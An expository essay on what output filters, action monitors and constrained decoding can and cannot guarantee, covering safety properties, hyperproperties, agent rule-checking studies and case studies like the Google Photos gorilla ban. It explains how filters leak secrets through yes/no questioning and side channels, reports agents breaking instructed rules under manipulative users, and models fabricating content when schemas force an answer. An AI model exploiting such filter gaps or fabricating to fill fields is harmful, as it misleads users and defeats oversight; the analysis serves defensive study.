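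A machine that does nothing satisfies many safety properties, because it never takes an action they forbid. Lamport's tutorial *Liveness* gives the example of mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time. This holds trivially if no process ever uses the resource. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request obeys every ban on harmful answers, including a ban on naming lethal doses, but it is useless to a pharmacist who needs to know those doses.

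Under the formal definition, a system that does nothing can still violate some safety properties. Alpern and Schneider mention the property that a variable has a different value in any two successive states, which a motionless system violates at once. They count it as a safety property, although an earlier definition by Lamport did not. Deadlines are a more practical example, since a system that does nothing will miss any deadline for action. Lamport points out in his tutorial that "this happens in less than a billion years" is a safety property, because an observer who has waited a billion years knows whether it has failed.

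The claim also fails when the property concerns conditions in the world that keep changing. The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*, an incident registry entry, describes a case from 17 November 2026. The car became stranded on the tracks at a crossing in the city centre. It reversed through the gate arm to get clear while the gates were down and the warning lights were flashing, damaging the barrier. The entry reports no collision with a train.

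An engineer might give such a car the rule "The car never drives into a barrier." This rule forbids an action of the car, so a car that stays on the tracks obeys it. "No train ever hits the car" is also a safety property, since a collision happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, but a car can violate it by standing still. A machine can often satisfy a list of prohibitions on its own actions by standing still, even where that is the most dangerous choice.

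The engineer needs to add a deadline, such as leaving the crossing within fifteen seconds of the first warning light. A liveness property, "the car eventually leaves the crossing", is too weak, because a car that leaves an hour after the train was due satisfies it, and so does one that a crew tows away after the collision. A car that does nothing breaks the deadline. But when the gates are down in front of the car and behind it, the car cannot meet the deadline without breaking the ban on hitting barriers, so the engineer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

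## Which safety requirements a check on outputs or actions can express

Output filters and action allowlists are *boundary checks*, which test outputs or actions as they leave a model, without looking inside it. Boundary checks cannot enforce some safety requirements, however carefully engineers build the checks. For example, a monitor that can only stop the car cannot make it leave the trolley crossing within the fifteen-second deadline.

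### What a monitor can enforce by halting a system

Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that mechanisms that watch a system step by step, and halt it when the next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties. Firewalls and most operating system protections work this way.

The monitor observes only one run, so its rule must judge each run separately, without reference to what the system might have done in other runs. The monitor also cannot observe future steps. If a run has begun in a forbidden way, the monitor cannot let it continue on the chance that a later step will correct it, because the system might stop before that step. And the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it. A rule that meets these conditions forbids certain beginnings that no continuation can repair, which makes it a safety property.

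One of Schneider's examples is the rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file, which a developer might use to prevent leaks. A monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt it when it next tries to send. In another example, a customer has paid a seller. A monitor can stop the seller's software from doing anything except serving that customer, but if the software does nothing, a monitor that can only halt it cannot make it deliver.

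Halting does not enforce every safety property either. "No user waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but the user keeps waiting after the system stops. Schneider points out that the rule becomes enforceable if the limit counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, since a halted system takes no steps, but the user may still wait forever. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refined the theory by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) note in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a monitor that can suppress or insert actions enforces a larger class of rules than one that can only halt the system. For example, a monitor that could drive the car forward might meet the deadline if the road ahead were clear.

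When a monitor cannot enforce a requirement, engineers can sometimes substitute a stricter one that it can enforce. For example, the ban on sending after reading a file prevents the program from leaking the file's contents in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file. Stricter substitutes block more, and the strictest possible one forbids every run.

Even the strict rule depends on the monitor recognising every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target." For example, a program might save the data to a shared folder that another program uploads every night.

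### Why secrecy is not a property of one run

Suppose a hotel's chatbot has the four-digit code for the front door so that it can help staff. The safety requirement is meant to keep strangers from learning the code, and the stated property is that the code never appears in a reply. A filter enforces this property perfectly. A stranger then asks whether the code is above 4999 and keeps halving the range with each answer. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 codes, which is enough to identify one among 10,000, so the stranger can learn the code without it ever appearing in a reply.

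A better list of forbidden strings would not solve this. Suppose the chatbot answers "yes" to the first question. The stranger learns nothing if the chatbot would have said "yes" whatever the code was, but rules out half the codes if it would have said "no" for a lower code. The conversation is the same in both cases, so no test of that conversation alone can show whether it leaked anything.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave a general theory of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, whereas a *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the full set of its runs. One example is *noninterference*, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. In one version, every run must have a matching run without the secret inputs that looks the same to the other users. Whether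 the system may produce one run therefore depends on whether it can also produce the other. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow response is acceptable if enough others are fast.

Blocking some of a system's runs can violate secrecy, although it can never violate an ordinary property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. But if a mechanism blocks every run except those that output the secret bit, the program always reveals it.

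The hotel's filter can leak the code in a similar way. A stranger asks the chatbot to list the numbers from 0000 to 4999. The filter withholds the list if it contains the code and lets it through otherwise, so the stranger learns which half the code is in. By halving the remaining range each time, the stranger can find the code with at most fourteen lists. This works even if the chatbot does not have the code, because the filter does. If the filter blanks out only the code, a single ordered list of all 10,000 numbers reveals it.

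A stranger can also ask each question in a separate conversation. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into several shares and can output one at a time, but must never output all of them across all its runs. A filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot enforce that requirement. A monitor with a record of every conversation could limit the number of answers about the code. If it allowed three yes-or-no answers, a stranger's chance of guessing the code in one try would be at most 8 in 10,000. But the monitor would have to recognise which questions were about the code, including indirect ones.

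Engineers who can analyse the program itself have other methods. Clarkson and Schneider proved that if a fixed number of runs is always enough to show a violation, engineers can check the requirement as an ordinary safety property of that many copies of the system running side by side. Clarkson, Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and others (2014) proposed logics for stating such requirements, because standard ones can refer to only one run at a time. The hotel can more easily adopt a stricter rule and keep the code out of both the chatbot and its filter, though staff then have to get the code somewhere else.

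### How many written requirements code can enforce

The theory establishes which requirements a boundary check can enforce, but not how common they are in practice. To investigate this for AI agents that use tools, Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, began by examining 80 safety and security benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In 49 of them (61%), the instructions contained no safety requirement at all. One of these tests whether agents refuse to forge a passport, although nothing in their instructions tells them to put safety before obedience. Another 19 (24%) gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven stated rules precise enough to verify, and the researchers could not classify the remaining five.

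They also tried to write precise rules for benchmarks that lacked them, but the test tasks often conflicted. In one benchmark for customer-relations software, two tasks contain almost identically worded questions about whether a potential customer counts as qualified. Answering is treated as a breach of privacy in one task but required in the other, so no single rule fits both.

The researchers then examined the requirements for three agents, which handled airline bookings, controlled functions in a car and managed medical records. They found that ordinary program code could enforce 42 of the 51 airline requirements, 17 of the 18 for the car and 34 of the 57 for medical records, a total of 93 out of 126 (74%). Simple checks were enough for 88 of those 93 (95%). Most of these checks test a tool call before it runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the user who wants to cancel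 it. Others require a fixed format, a confirmation from the user or a message written in advance. The remaining five requirements, all for medical records, needed code that tracks the order of actions or the flow of information.

The 74% comes from three agents with narrow jobs and a small set of tools, so it is not an estimate for safety requirements in general. The airline and car rules come from two of the few benchmarks that had precise rules. No precise rules existed for the medical agent, so the researchers had language models write them, partly with a prompt that asked for verifiable rules. This could have raised the figure, although the medical share, 60%, is the lowest of the three. Hong and colleagues regard their count as a lower bound because other engineers might find ways to enforce more of the rules.

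The requirements that code could not enforce were of four kinds:

- *Manner*: a medical assistant should remain neutral in tone.
- *No fabrication*: the airline agent should give no information that did not come from the user or its tools.
- *Procedure*: the agent should ask for the user's details before the details of the trip.
- *Common sense*: the agent has to judge, for instance, whether a user has explicitly asked for something.

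The procedural rules show that a requirement can have the right logical form and still be hard to enforce. "Never ask about the trip before the user's details" is a safety property, and a monitor that recognised both events could enforce it. But the agent asks its questions in free text and can word the same question in countless ways. "Use no other tool until the user has logged in" has the same form and is easy to enforce, because every tool call passes through code. Hong and colleagues suggest splitting the booking between agents that each handle one stage, so that code could control the order of the conversation.

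### What the checks did to violations and task success

In their third study, Hong and colleagues compared runs of the three agents in which the checks blocked violations with runs in which the checks only recorded them. The agents had the full rules in their instructions in both cases, and a language model simulated the user. For the medical agent, the researchers built checks for 23 of the 34 enforceable rules and added 50 tasks in which the user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking a rule.

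| Tasks | Model | Runs with a violation, without checks | Task success without checks | Task success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline (50) | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car (100) | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records (300) | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative user (50) | GPT-5 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

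With the checks on, the violation rate was necessarily zero in every row, because the checks rejected every tool call that would have counted as a violation. The rates without checks are more informative because they show how often these models broke rules that were in their instructions. Those rates may be somewhat too high. If a check needed information that the agent had not supplied, the researchers went back a step and asked for it, and counted the run as a violation if the agent could not provide it. Both models are also old, and the drop from 52% to 20% between them suggests that newer ones would break fewer rules.

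The car benchmark's own score for following the rules rose from 0.83 to 0.97. This score relies partly on a language model's judgement and also covers rules that the checks do not enforce. Unlike the zeros, the rise did not follow automatically from how the checks worked.

Task success rose in every comparison, although critics of such checks often expect them to get in the agent's way. The gains were statistically significant for the car and medical agents but not for the airline agent, where the difference with GPT-5 was one task out of 50. The medical result also depends on the baseline. An agent with general-purpose web requests instead of specialised tools succeeded on 64% of tasks without checks, and the rise from there to 67% was not significant. The researchers read the records of the runs and offer a plausible explanation for the gains. When a check rejects a call, the agent receives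 an explanation of which rule the call broke, so it can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

### When a word match replaces a judgement

Hong and colleagues note that engineers can sometimes reword a requirement so that code can enforce it. For example, one airline rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it. They suggest instead blocking the compensation tools until the user's response exactly matches the word "compensation". A program can check this without judgement, but it can block compensation the user has asked for and allow compensation the user hasn't.

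A check for the word "compensation" blocks payments that the original rule allows. A passenger who writes "I want my money back for the nine-hour delay" has explicitly asked, but has not used the word. The same goes for a passenger who misspells it or asks in Spanish. If the whole message has to match, even "I would like compensation" fails.

The substitute also permits offers that the original rule forbids. If the agent writes that passengers who want a voucher should type "compensation", and the passenger does, the match succeeds even though the agent raised the subject. The agent could also promise a payment in the chat without using any tool, because the substitute restricts payments rather than offers. Loosening the match to accept any message that contains the word would let through more genuine requests, but also "I'm not after compensation, I just want to get home."

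The substitute forbids some things the original allows and allows some things the original forbids, so it is neither weaker nor stronger, although Hong and colleagues call it weaker but more precise. A strictly stronger rule about payments would take the compensation tools away from the agent and send every request to a member of staff. The agent could then never pay anyone who had not asked, though it could still make promises in the chat. Passengers who did ask would have to wait.

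The purpose of the rule determines which mistakes matter more. If the airline only wants to avoid paying people who would not have complained, a blocked request does it little harm, and the passenger bears the loss. If the law entitles passengers to the money, wrongly blocking them may be the more serious mistake.

### Harms that a filter cannot recognise

Code cannot check whether a passenger has really asked for compensation, because nobody has defined precisely enough what counts as asking. Even a precise definition may not be enough. Amer and Long, with Kinczel, consider a language model that can produce any finite text, and a rule that forbids some of those texts. They prove that a filter can block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide, for any text, whether the rule forbids it. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not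 for the rule "no program that would delete the user's files when run", because no algorithm can predict for every program whether it would delete them. A filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many harmless ones.

Amer and colleagues show that checking actions instead of text helps. If a monitor observes every action and can block each one, it can stop a program that is about to delete a file without having to predict the deletion beforehand. The theorem also does not apply to a model whose output length is limited. An exact filter then exists in principle, but engineers may have no practical way to find or run it.

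A filter may also have too little computing time to recognise a harm. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell certain prompts that lead to harmful replies from innocent ones. They also prove that a model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

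Both results assume, as cryptography does, that certain problems take a large amount of computation to solve. They also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. The result for prompts requires the filter to have much less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues think this is realistic, because an operator with an equally capable filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make sure that the filter was safe. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) likewise describes filters as having to make fast decisions from a fairly shallow analysis. The result for outputs can also hold for a powerful filter, but it requires a kind of harm that takes more computation to recognise than the filter can perform.

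These theorems concern the worst case. They show that such models and harms can exist, but not that any particular model in use is one of them, or that filters often fail in ordinary use. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's own. That may be true of a filter that must stop every kind of harm from every possible model, but it does not follow for a filter with a narrower task. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are "trivial to construct" when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful.

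The theorem of Amer and colleagues also does not rule out filters that rarely make mistakes. Some finite collection of texts accounts for 99% of what a model writes in ordinary use. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in this collection never lets a forbidden text through, and wrongly blocks less than 1% of outputs. Such a filter always exists, although for some rules no general method can produce it.

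A filter's low average error rate is less reassuring when the filter lets some forbidden texts through, because attackers look for those texts. Suppose one use in 10,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is then at least $10 per use, however well the filter does on ordinary traffic.

A narrow, well-defined rule can remove this weakness for the property it states. No attacker can get sixteen digits in a row past a working filter that checks every reply for them, and the check takes almost no computation however large the model is. The filter has to check replies because the theorem about prompts holds for any definition of harm, however narrow, so it still applies to a filter that tries to recognise which customers are after card numbers. A filter on replies doesn't need to recognise those customers, but its task is easy only because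 it looks for digits and not for theft.

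## Constrained decoding: valid form with wrong content

Like the check for sixteen digits, constrained decoding usually concerns only the form of a text. Developers mostly use it to make models write JSON, a text format of named fields that other programs can read. A *schema* lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. A program that receives the output can then rely on finding a date in the date field, but the date may be wrong.

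### How the decoder enforces a format

Before the model writes each token, a *monitor* checks, for every candidate, whether the text so far plus that token still has a permitted completion. The decoder masks the tokens that fail, which means setting their probability to zero. It then renormalises, dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again, and draws the next token from the result:

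p′(token) = p(token) / Z for permitted tokens, and 0 for all others

Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens. The decoder repeats these steps until the text is finished.

*ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the monitor with the task of writing a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. After "1+2", the monitor must reject another plus sign, because the sum would then contain the even number 2. It must allow another 2, because the text could still become "1+221", a correct answer.

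A monitor is *sound* if every beginning it accepts has a permitted completion, and *complete* if it accepts every beginning that has one. The decoder is sound if every text it returns is permitted, and complete if each permitted text has a nonzero probability of being returned. A reliable check of the finished text makes the decoder sound even when the monitor is not, though the decoder may then spend time on beginnings that have no permitted completion. For ordinary formats such as JSON, engineers can build monitors that are both sound and complete. Both terms refer only to the set of permitted texts, so a decoder that always returns false information in the correct format is still sound.

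### What the mask removes

Suppose a hospital's software uses a model to check whether a patient can safely take penicillin, and the patient's notes do not mention allergies. The model gives a probability of 0.7 to "I cannot tell", 0.2 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no". (For simplicity, each answer is one token.) If the schema permits only "yes" and "no", then Z, the total probability of the permitted answers, is 0.3. The decoder returns "yes" with probability 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, and "no" with probability about 0.33. If it returns "yes", a nurse reading the record sees no sign that the model's most likely answer was "I cannot tell". The operator could preserve some evidence of the doubt by logging Z, although Z can also be low for a harmless reason, such as the model's tendency to start with a greeting.

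When answers consist of several tokens, masking can also change which permitted answer is more likely. Suppose a lift inspection form permits "safe" and "not safe". The model starts with "safe" with probability 0.2 and "not" with probability 0.8, but after "not" it continues with "inspected" 95% of the time and "safe" 5% of the time. Without the mask, "safe" is five times as likely as "not safe" (0.2 against 0.04). The mask allows both opening words and then forces "safe" after "not", so the form reads "not safe" 80% of the time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that correct this distortion by sampling whole texts in proportion to the model's original probabilities. Exact correction takes too much computation in practice, so these methods approximate it. In this example, exact correction would make the form read "safe" 83% of the time, even though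 the model's most likely answer, with probability 0.76, was "not inspected".

Masking can also help. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking never lowers the probability of a correct answer that the schema permits, provided the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. This is because the mask divides the answer's probability by Z at each step, and Z is never greater than one. In the hospital example, if the correct answer is "yes", its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.67. But if the correct answer is "I cannot tell", which the schema does not permit, its probability falls from 0.7 to zero.

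### Forms with no place for a refusal

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested thirteen models on questions they could not answer from the input. In one set, the models saw a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply, and had to describe how people had reacted. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it invented a reaction in one of forty trials. When a schema required it to fill in a sentiment, a list of themes and a representative quote, it invented a reaction in all forty. When the schema also offered "insufficient evidence" or an empty value for each field, it never invented one.

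In this experiment the schema was only an instruction in the prompt, so the models could break it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused in prose in all 40 trials, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39 of 53. A program that expects JSON would crash on these refusals, but somebody would notice. A decoder that enforced the schema would have made these prose refusals impossible.

The type of field also mattered. Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. In all twenty trials, the model chose a customer sentiment, such as "frustrated", from a fixed list. In the free-text field for a customer quote, it never invented one, writing instead that no quote was available. A fixed list allows such a disclaimer only if its designer includes one as an option.

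A schema that lets a model express doubt does not always stop it from inventing content. Usman also tested nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They invented reactions in 65% to 100% of trials even when they answered in prose, so the schema was not the main cause of their errors. Usman enforced a schema on five of them that permitted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. None of the five used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the quote in forty trials each.

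Valid form is weak evidence of correct content even when the question has an answer. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON for 99.9% of 5,000 text records, but its score for correct values was 82.5%. The best of the 21 models scored 83.0%. *ExtractBench* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error: omissions, where the model leaves out information in the document, and hallucinations, where it fills a field that should be empty. A schema that makes every field required rules out omissions but encourages hallucinations, which can pass false information to other programs.

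### Two studies of small models

These results don't show how much harm the mask itself does. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing a schema, using three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The main tasks were two-step arithmetic, joining the last letters of words, tracking who holds an object, true-or-false logic, and choosing the arguments of a tool call. In a separate test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries.

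| Task and method | Valid form | Correct answer in any form | Correct and usable | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main suite, JSON requested | 61.5% | 19.7% | 12.0% | 49.5% |
| Main suite, schema enforced | 100% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 88.9% |
| Calendar, JSON requested | 100% | not reported | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Calendar, schema enforced | 100% | not reported | 48.0% | 52.0% |

In the main suite, enforcement reduced the share of usable answers by only one percentage point, because many of the correct answers it lost had been in malformed objects that a program would have rejected anyway. But it also made failures harder to detect. A program could have rejected 38.5% of the outputs for their form alone without the mask, but would have accepted nearly all of them with it, even though almost nine in ten were wrong.

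The calendar test had no malformed objects to repair, so enforcing the schema only made the results worse. One request was for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The enforced entry had the right date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes. A calendar program would have accepted it and blocked out three hours. All 104 failures under the enforced schema included a wrong duration.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found a much larger benefit. The study tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or calling a function. Constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs to 100% for every model and the content accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from 0.771 to 0.986. On the receipt task, two other models had written prices as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) instead of numbers,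 and constrained decoding corrected this completely. With only 14 tasks per model, each task counts for about 0.07 of the accuracy score, so a few such corrections account for most of Llama's gain.

The mask could not supply what a model had left out. One task called for a web search and then an email, but the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, only called the search function. The output was still valid because the schema required at least one call. A stricter schema could have forced the second call, but that call might not have been useful. The Llama model made both calls and received full marks, but the body of its email contained only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

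Part of the disagreement between the two studies comes from scoring. Chavan's unconstrained models scored zero on the receipt when they wrote the right price in the wrong type, while Ray's measure of correct answers counted a right answer even in a malformed object. Ray's stricter measure, usable answers, shows almost no loss in the main suite. One of Ray's models, SmolLM2, even gained accuracy from the mask, because it did so badly when only asked for JSON.

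The tasks also differed. Chavan's extraction tasks required models to copy information from the prompt, but Ray's arithmetic tasks required intermediate steps, and the enforced schema had a field only for the answer. When Ray requested JSON without enforcing it, 32.2% of the arithmetic outputs contained the right answer, but only 3.3% were both right and usable. The models probably wrote the intermediate steps outside the JSON object. Enforcing the schema prevented this, and the share of right answers fell to 5.3%.

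Neither explanation accounts for the calendar error, because the model only had to copy the number 30 and the schema permitted any whole number of minutes from one upwards. By Nguyen and colleagues' theorem, the mask should have done no harm unless it excluded the text the model would otherwise have written. This can happen because many texts represent the same JSON object, and a decoder may allow only one order of fields or one way of spacing them. Chavan's study could not have detected this kind of error in its function-calling tasks, because its score checked only whether each required argument was present, so Leo's three-hour meeting would have received full marks.

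### Results on larger models

Both studies used models with at most 4 billion parameters, which have little spare capacity. Lee and colleagues tested ten models, including open-weight ones with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic. For the open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy, or gained some, when the researchers asked for a format without enforcing it.

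One of those three, GPT-5.4-nano, did far worse under enforcement. Its accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 59 points when the researchers enforced an XML format, but by less than three when they only asked for XML. Under enforcement, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Enforcing JSON caused no such loss, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI had trained the model mainly for JSON.

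*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) also separates the effect of the request from that of the mask, but attributes most of the accuracy loss to the mask. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points across three models. Enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, though the gpt-oss-20b figure is noisy. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, kept the prompt and expected format the same and found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding on models with up to 27 billion parameters. Because results vary this much, an average from one set of models is a poor guide to another, and developers have to compare both methods on the model they will use.

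*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested larger commercial models that were asked for JSON without a token mask to enforce it. On hard mathematics problems, a detailed JSON schema made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88.7% with it and 89.3% in free text. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because its answers ran into the length limit, and reached 84.0% when the limit was quadrupled. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on a harder mathematics competition, but that is seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance. Greater capability therefore seems to reduce the accuracy lost to formatting, at least on questions that have an answer the schema permits. GPT-5.5, also a large commercial model, invented reactions in every trial when a schema gave it no way to express doubt.

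### When the grammar encodes a safety rule

Developers can also use masks for rules other than formats, from blocking memorised passages to preventing errors in programs. In some of these uses, form and purpose nearly coincide. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) builds constraints from the official specifications of web services such as Google Calendar and Slack. The constraints eliminated illegal addresses, methods and arguments, and on average roughly tripled the share of correct requests when models had to write the whole request. A request with a nonexistent argument is almost always a mistake, so preventing it usually helps, but the constraints still allow a legal request that deletes the wrong meeting.

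*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) encodes an explicit safety rule for C programs that covers three errors: following a null pointer (a memory address that leads nowhere), dividing by zero, and using a variable before it has a value. While the model writes, an automated solver checks whether the program so far can still be completed without any of these errors. In one example, the model writes code that reads from a list called arr. The decoder allows this because an earlier line, assert(arr), stops the program if the list is missing. When the researchers deleted that line, the decoder blocked the bracket that begins the read.

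The rule does not cover everything that makes a C program unsafe. The system has no full model of memory, and Maghera and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot enforce robust memory safety. A program that follows the rule could still read past the end of a list. The rule also doesn't require the program to do its job, so an empty function satisfies it.

In the tests, the decoder did not always guarantee that programs followed the rule. A 13-billion-parameter model wrote programs for 77 tasks, and the solver had five seconds for each check. Between 22% and 25% of the checks timed out, and the decoder accepted those tokens provisionally because a later check could still confirm the whole program up to that point. The system has a conservative mode that rejects any token the solver cannot confirm in time, which restores the guarantee but blocks some safe programs.

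Even a confirmed program depends on assumptions about how it will be built and used. C programmers often disable all assert lines in the released version with a standard setting called NDEBUG, which would remove the protection for arr. If the assert line stays, the program halts when the list is missing. That may be acceptable in a spreadsheet, but in an infusion pump it could endanger the patient.

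### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Ray, Fan, and Lee and colleagues all recommend letting the model reason in free text and imposing the format afterwards. The mask then doesn't restrict the reasoning, and the final step only has to copy the result into the required format.

Lee and colleagues tested calling the model twice, first to answer in prose and then to convert the answer to the required format. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Hidden reasoning before a formatted answer in a single call improved accuracy in 43 comparisons and worsened it in 11. In Fan's experiments, formatting the answer afterwards recovered about 80% of the accuracy that Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost and 87% of what GPT-4o-mini had lost. Ray found a similar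 benefit in a smaller test of four small models. Their accuracy was 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema and 40.7% when they reasoned first, though nearly all the outputs were valid in both cases.

This remedy does not help if the form has no place for the conclusion. A model may reason correctly that the patient's notes do not mention allergies, but a schema that permits only "yes" and "no" will still force it to choose one. Usman ran GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, and it still invented a reaction in all forty trials with compulsory fields. The model stopped inventing reactions when it had the option to answer "insufficient evidence".

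The hospital's developers therefore need to add "cannot tell" to the penicillin form and test whether their model uses it. They also have to decide what the software does with that answer. If the software withholds penicillin only when the answer is "no", a patient whose allergies nobody has checked will still receive the drug.

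## Output filters in content moderation, privacy and copyright

Many output filters, like schemas, work on form alone. These *surface filters* search for particular words, names or labels and block anything that contains them. A *classifier* is a learned model meant to assess meaning instead. It scores how likely a text or image is to belong to a category, such as threats, and the operator blocks whatever scores above a chosen threshold.

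A surface filter can guarantee a property that is stated in plain terms. If a platform withholds every post that contains a listed word, no published post contains one. A filter built on a classifier can guarantee only a property of the classifier's scores, such as "no published post scored above 0.8". The platform wants to publish no threats, but the classifier may give a real threat a score of 0.3, and the filter would then let it through. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that classifier-based filters vary in precision and accuracy.

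### Word lists and user posts

A surface filter's guarantee is of little use if the listed words are a poor guide to the harm. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017), Davidson, Warmsley, Macy and Weber collected about 25,000 tweets that each contained a term from Hatebase, a public list of words used in hate speech, and had at least three people read each one. By majority vote, the readers classed only 5% of the tweets as hate speech, 76% as offensive but not hateful, and about 17% as neither.

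A platform that removed hate speech by deleting every match would therefore have deleted about nineteen other tweets for each hateful one. Many of the offensive tweets among them might have broken the platform's rules against abuse. But even counting only the tweets that readers found neither hateful nor offensive, the list would have removed about three for each hateful one.

The study could not count the hateful tweets that the list missed, since every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, but such tweets are easy to write. A post telling a neighbour "your kind should all be shipped home" contains no slur, so it passes the filter. A good classifier could recognise the hostility, and could also tell that a victim who quotes a slur is reporting abuse. The platform would then have to accept the classifier's errors, including some that a list would not make.

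### Where the surface is the purpose

Customer service software often shows a payment card number as a row of dots followed by the last four digits. The mask is meant to stop employees and passers-by from copying the full number off the screen, and it does, because the other digits are not shown. The software also has an easier task than the chatbot's card filter, because it takes the number from a database field that holds nothing else and does not have to recognise a card number in free text.

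The mask works even when it hides only part of the number. Suppose a screen shows the first six and last four digits of a sixteen-digit card number. The six hidden digits have a million possible values, and the card's checksum rules out nine in ten, leaving 100,000 candidates. An onlooker is unlikely to guess the right one before the bank notices the failed payments.

Masking a card number on screen does not stop a thief who breaks into the database from reading it there. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, therefore has separate requirements for masking displayed numbers and for making stored numbers unreadable.

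### The missing gorillas in Google Photos

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google's photo app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and used a surface filter to stop the app from applying the label. It also promised longer-term work, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces", as PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) recounts.

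Eight years later, reporters for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) tested the app with 44 images. It found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. Apple's app had the same gap. Both apps could find lemurs, which are primates but look much less like people.

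The ban prevents the original insult completely, because the app cannot call anyone a gorilla if it never uses the word. A better classifier could not rule out the insult, because even a very rare error recurs when an app labels billions of photos. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label "at least for a while", arguing that people rarely need to label a gorilla and a single error can do great social damage. Google gave the newspaper a similar reason, saying the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm."

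But Google had promised to improve recognition as well as end the insult, and the ban provides no evidence of improvement. Two former employees told the newspaper that the error arose because the training images included too few Black people. Once the app no longer labels anything a gorilla, users can't tell whether that fault has been fixed. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, guessed that Google and Apple could by then tell primates from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. He also asked how anyone could trust the software in other situations.

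There is some evidence of similar faults in other Google products. According to a former employee, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, and the company fixed this before release. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 test in which a Google image service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". A ban on the names of apes would not have prevented that label. Because these were different products, neither case proves that the photo app still had the fault.

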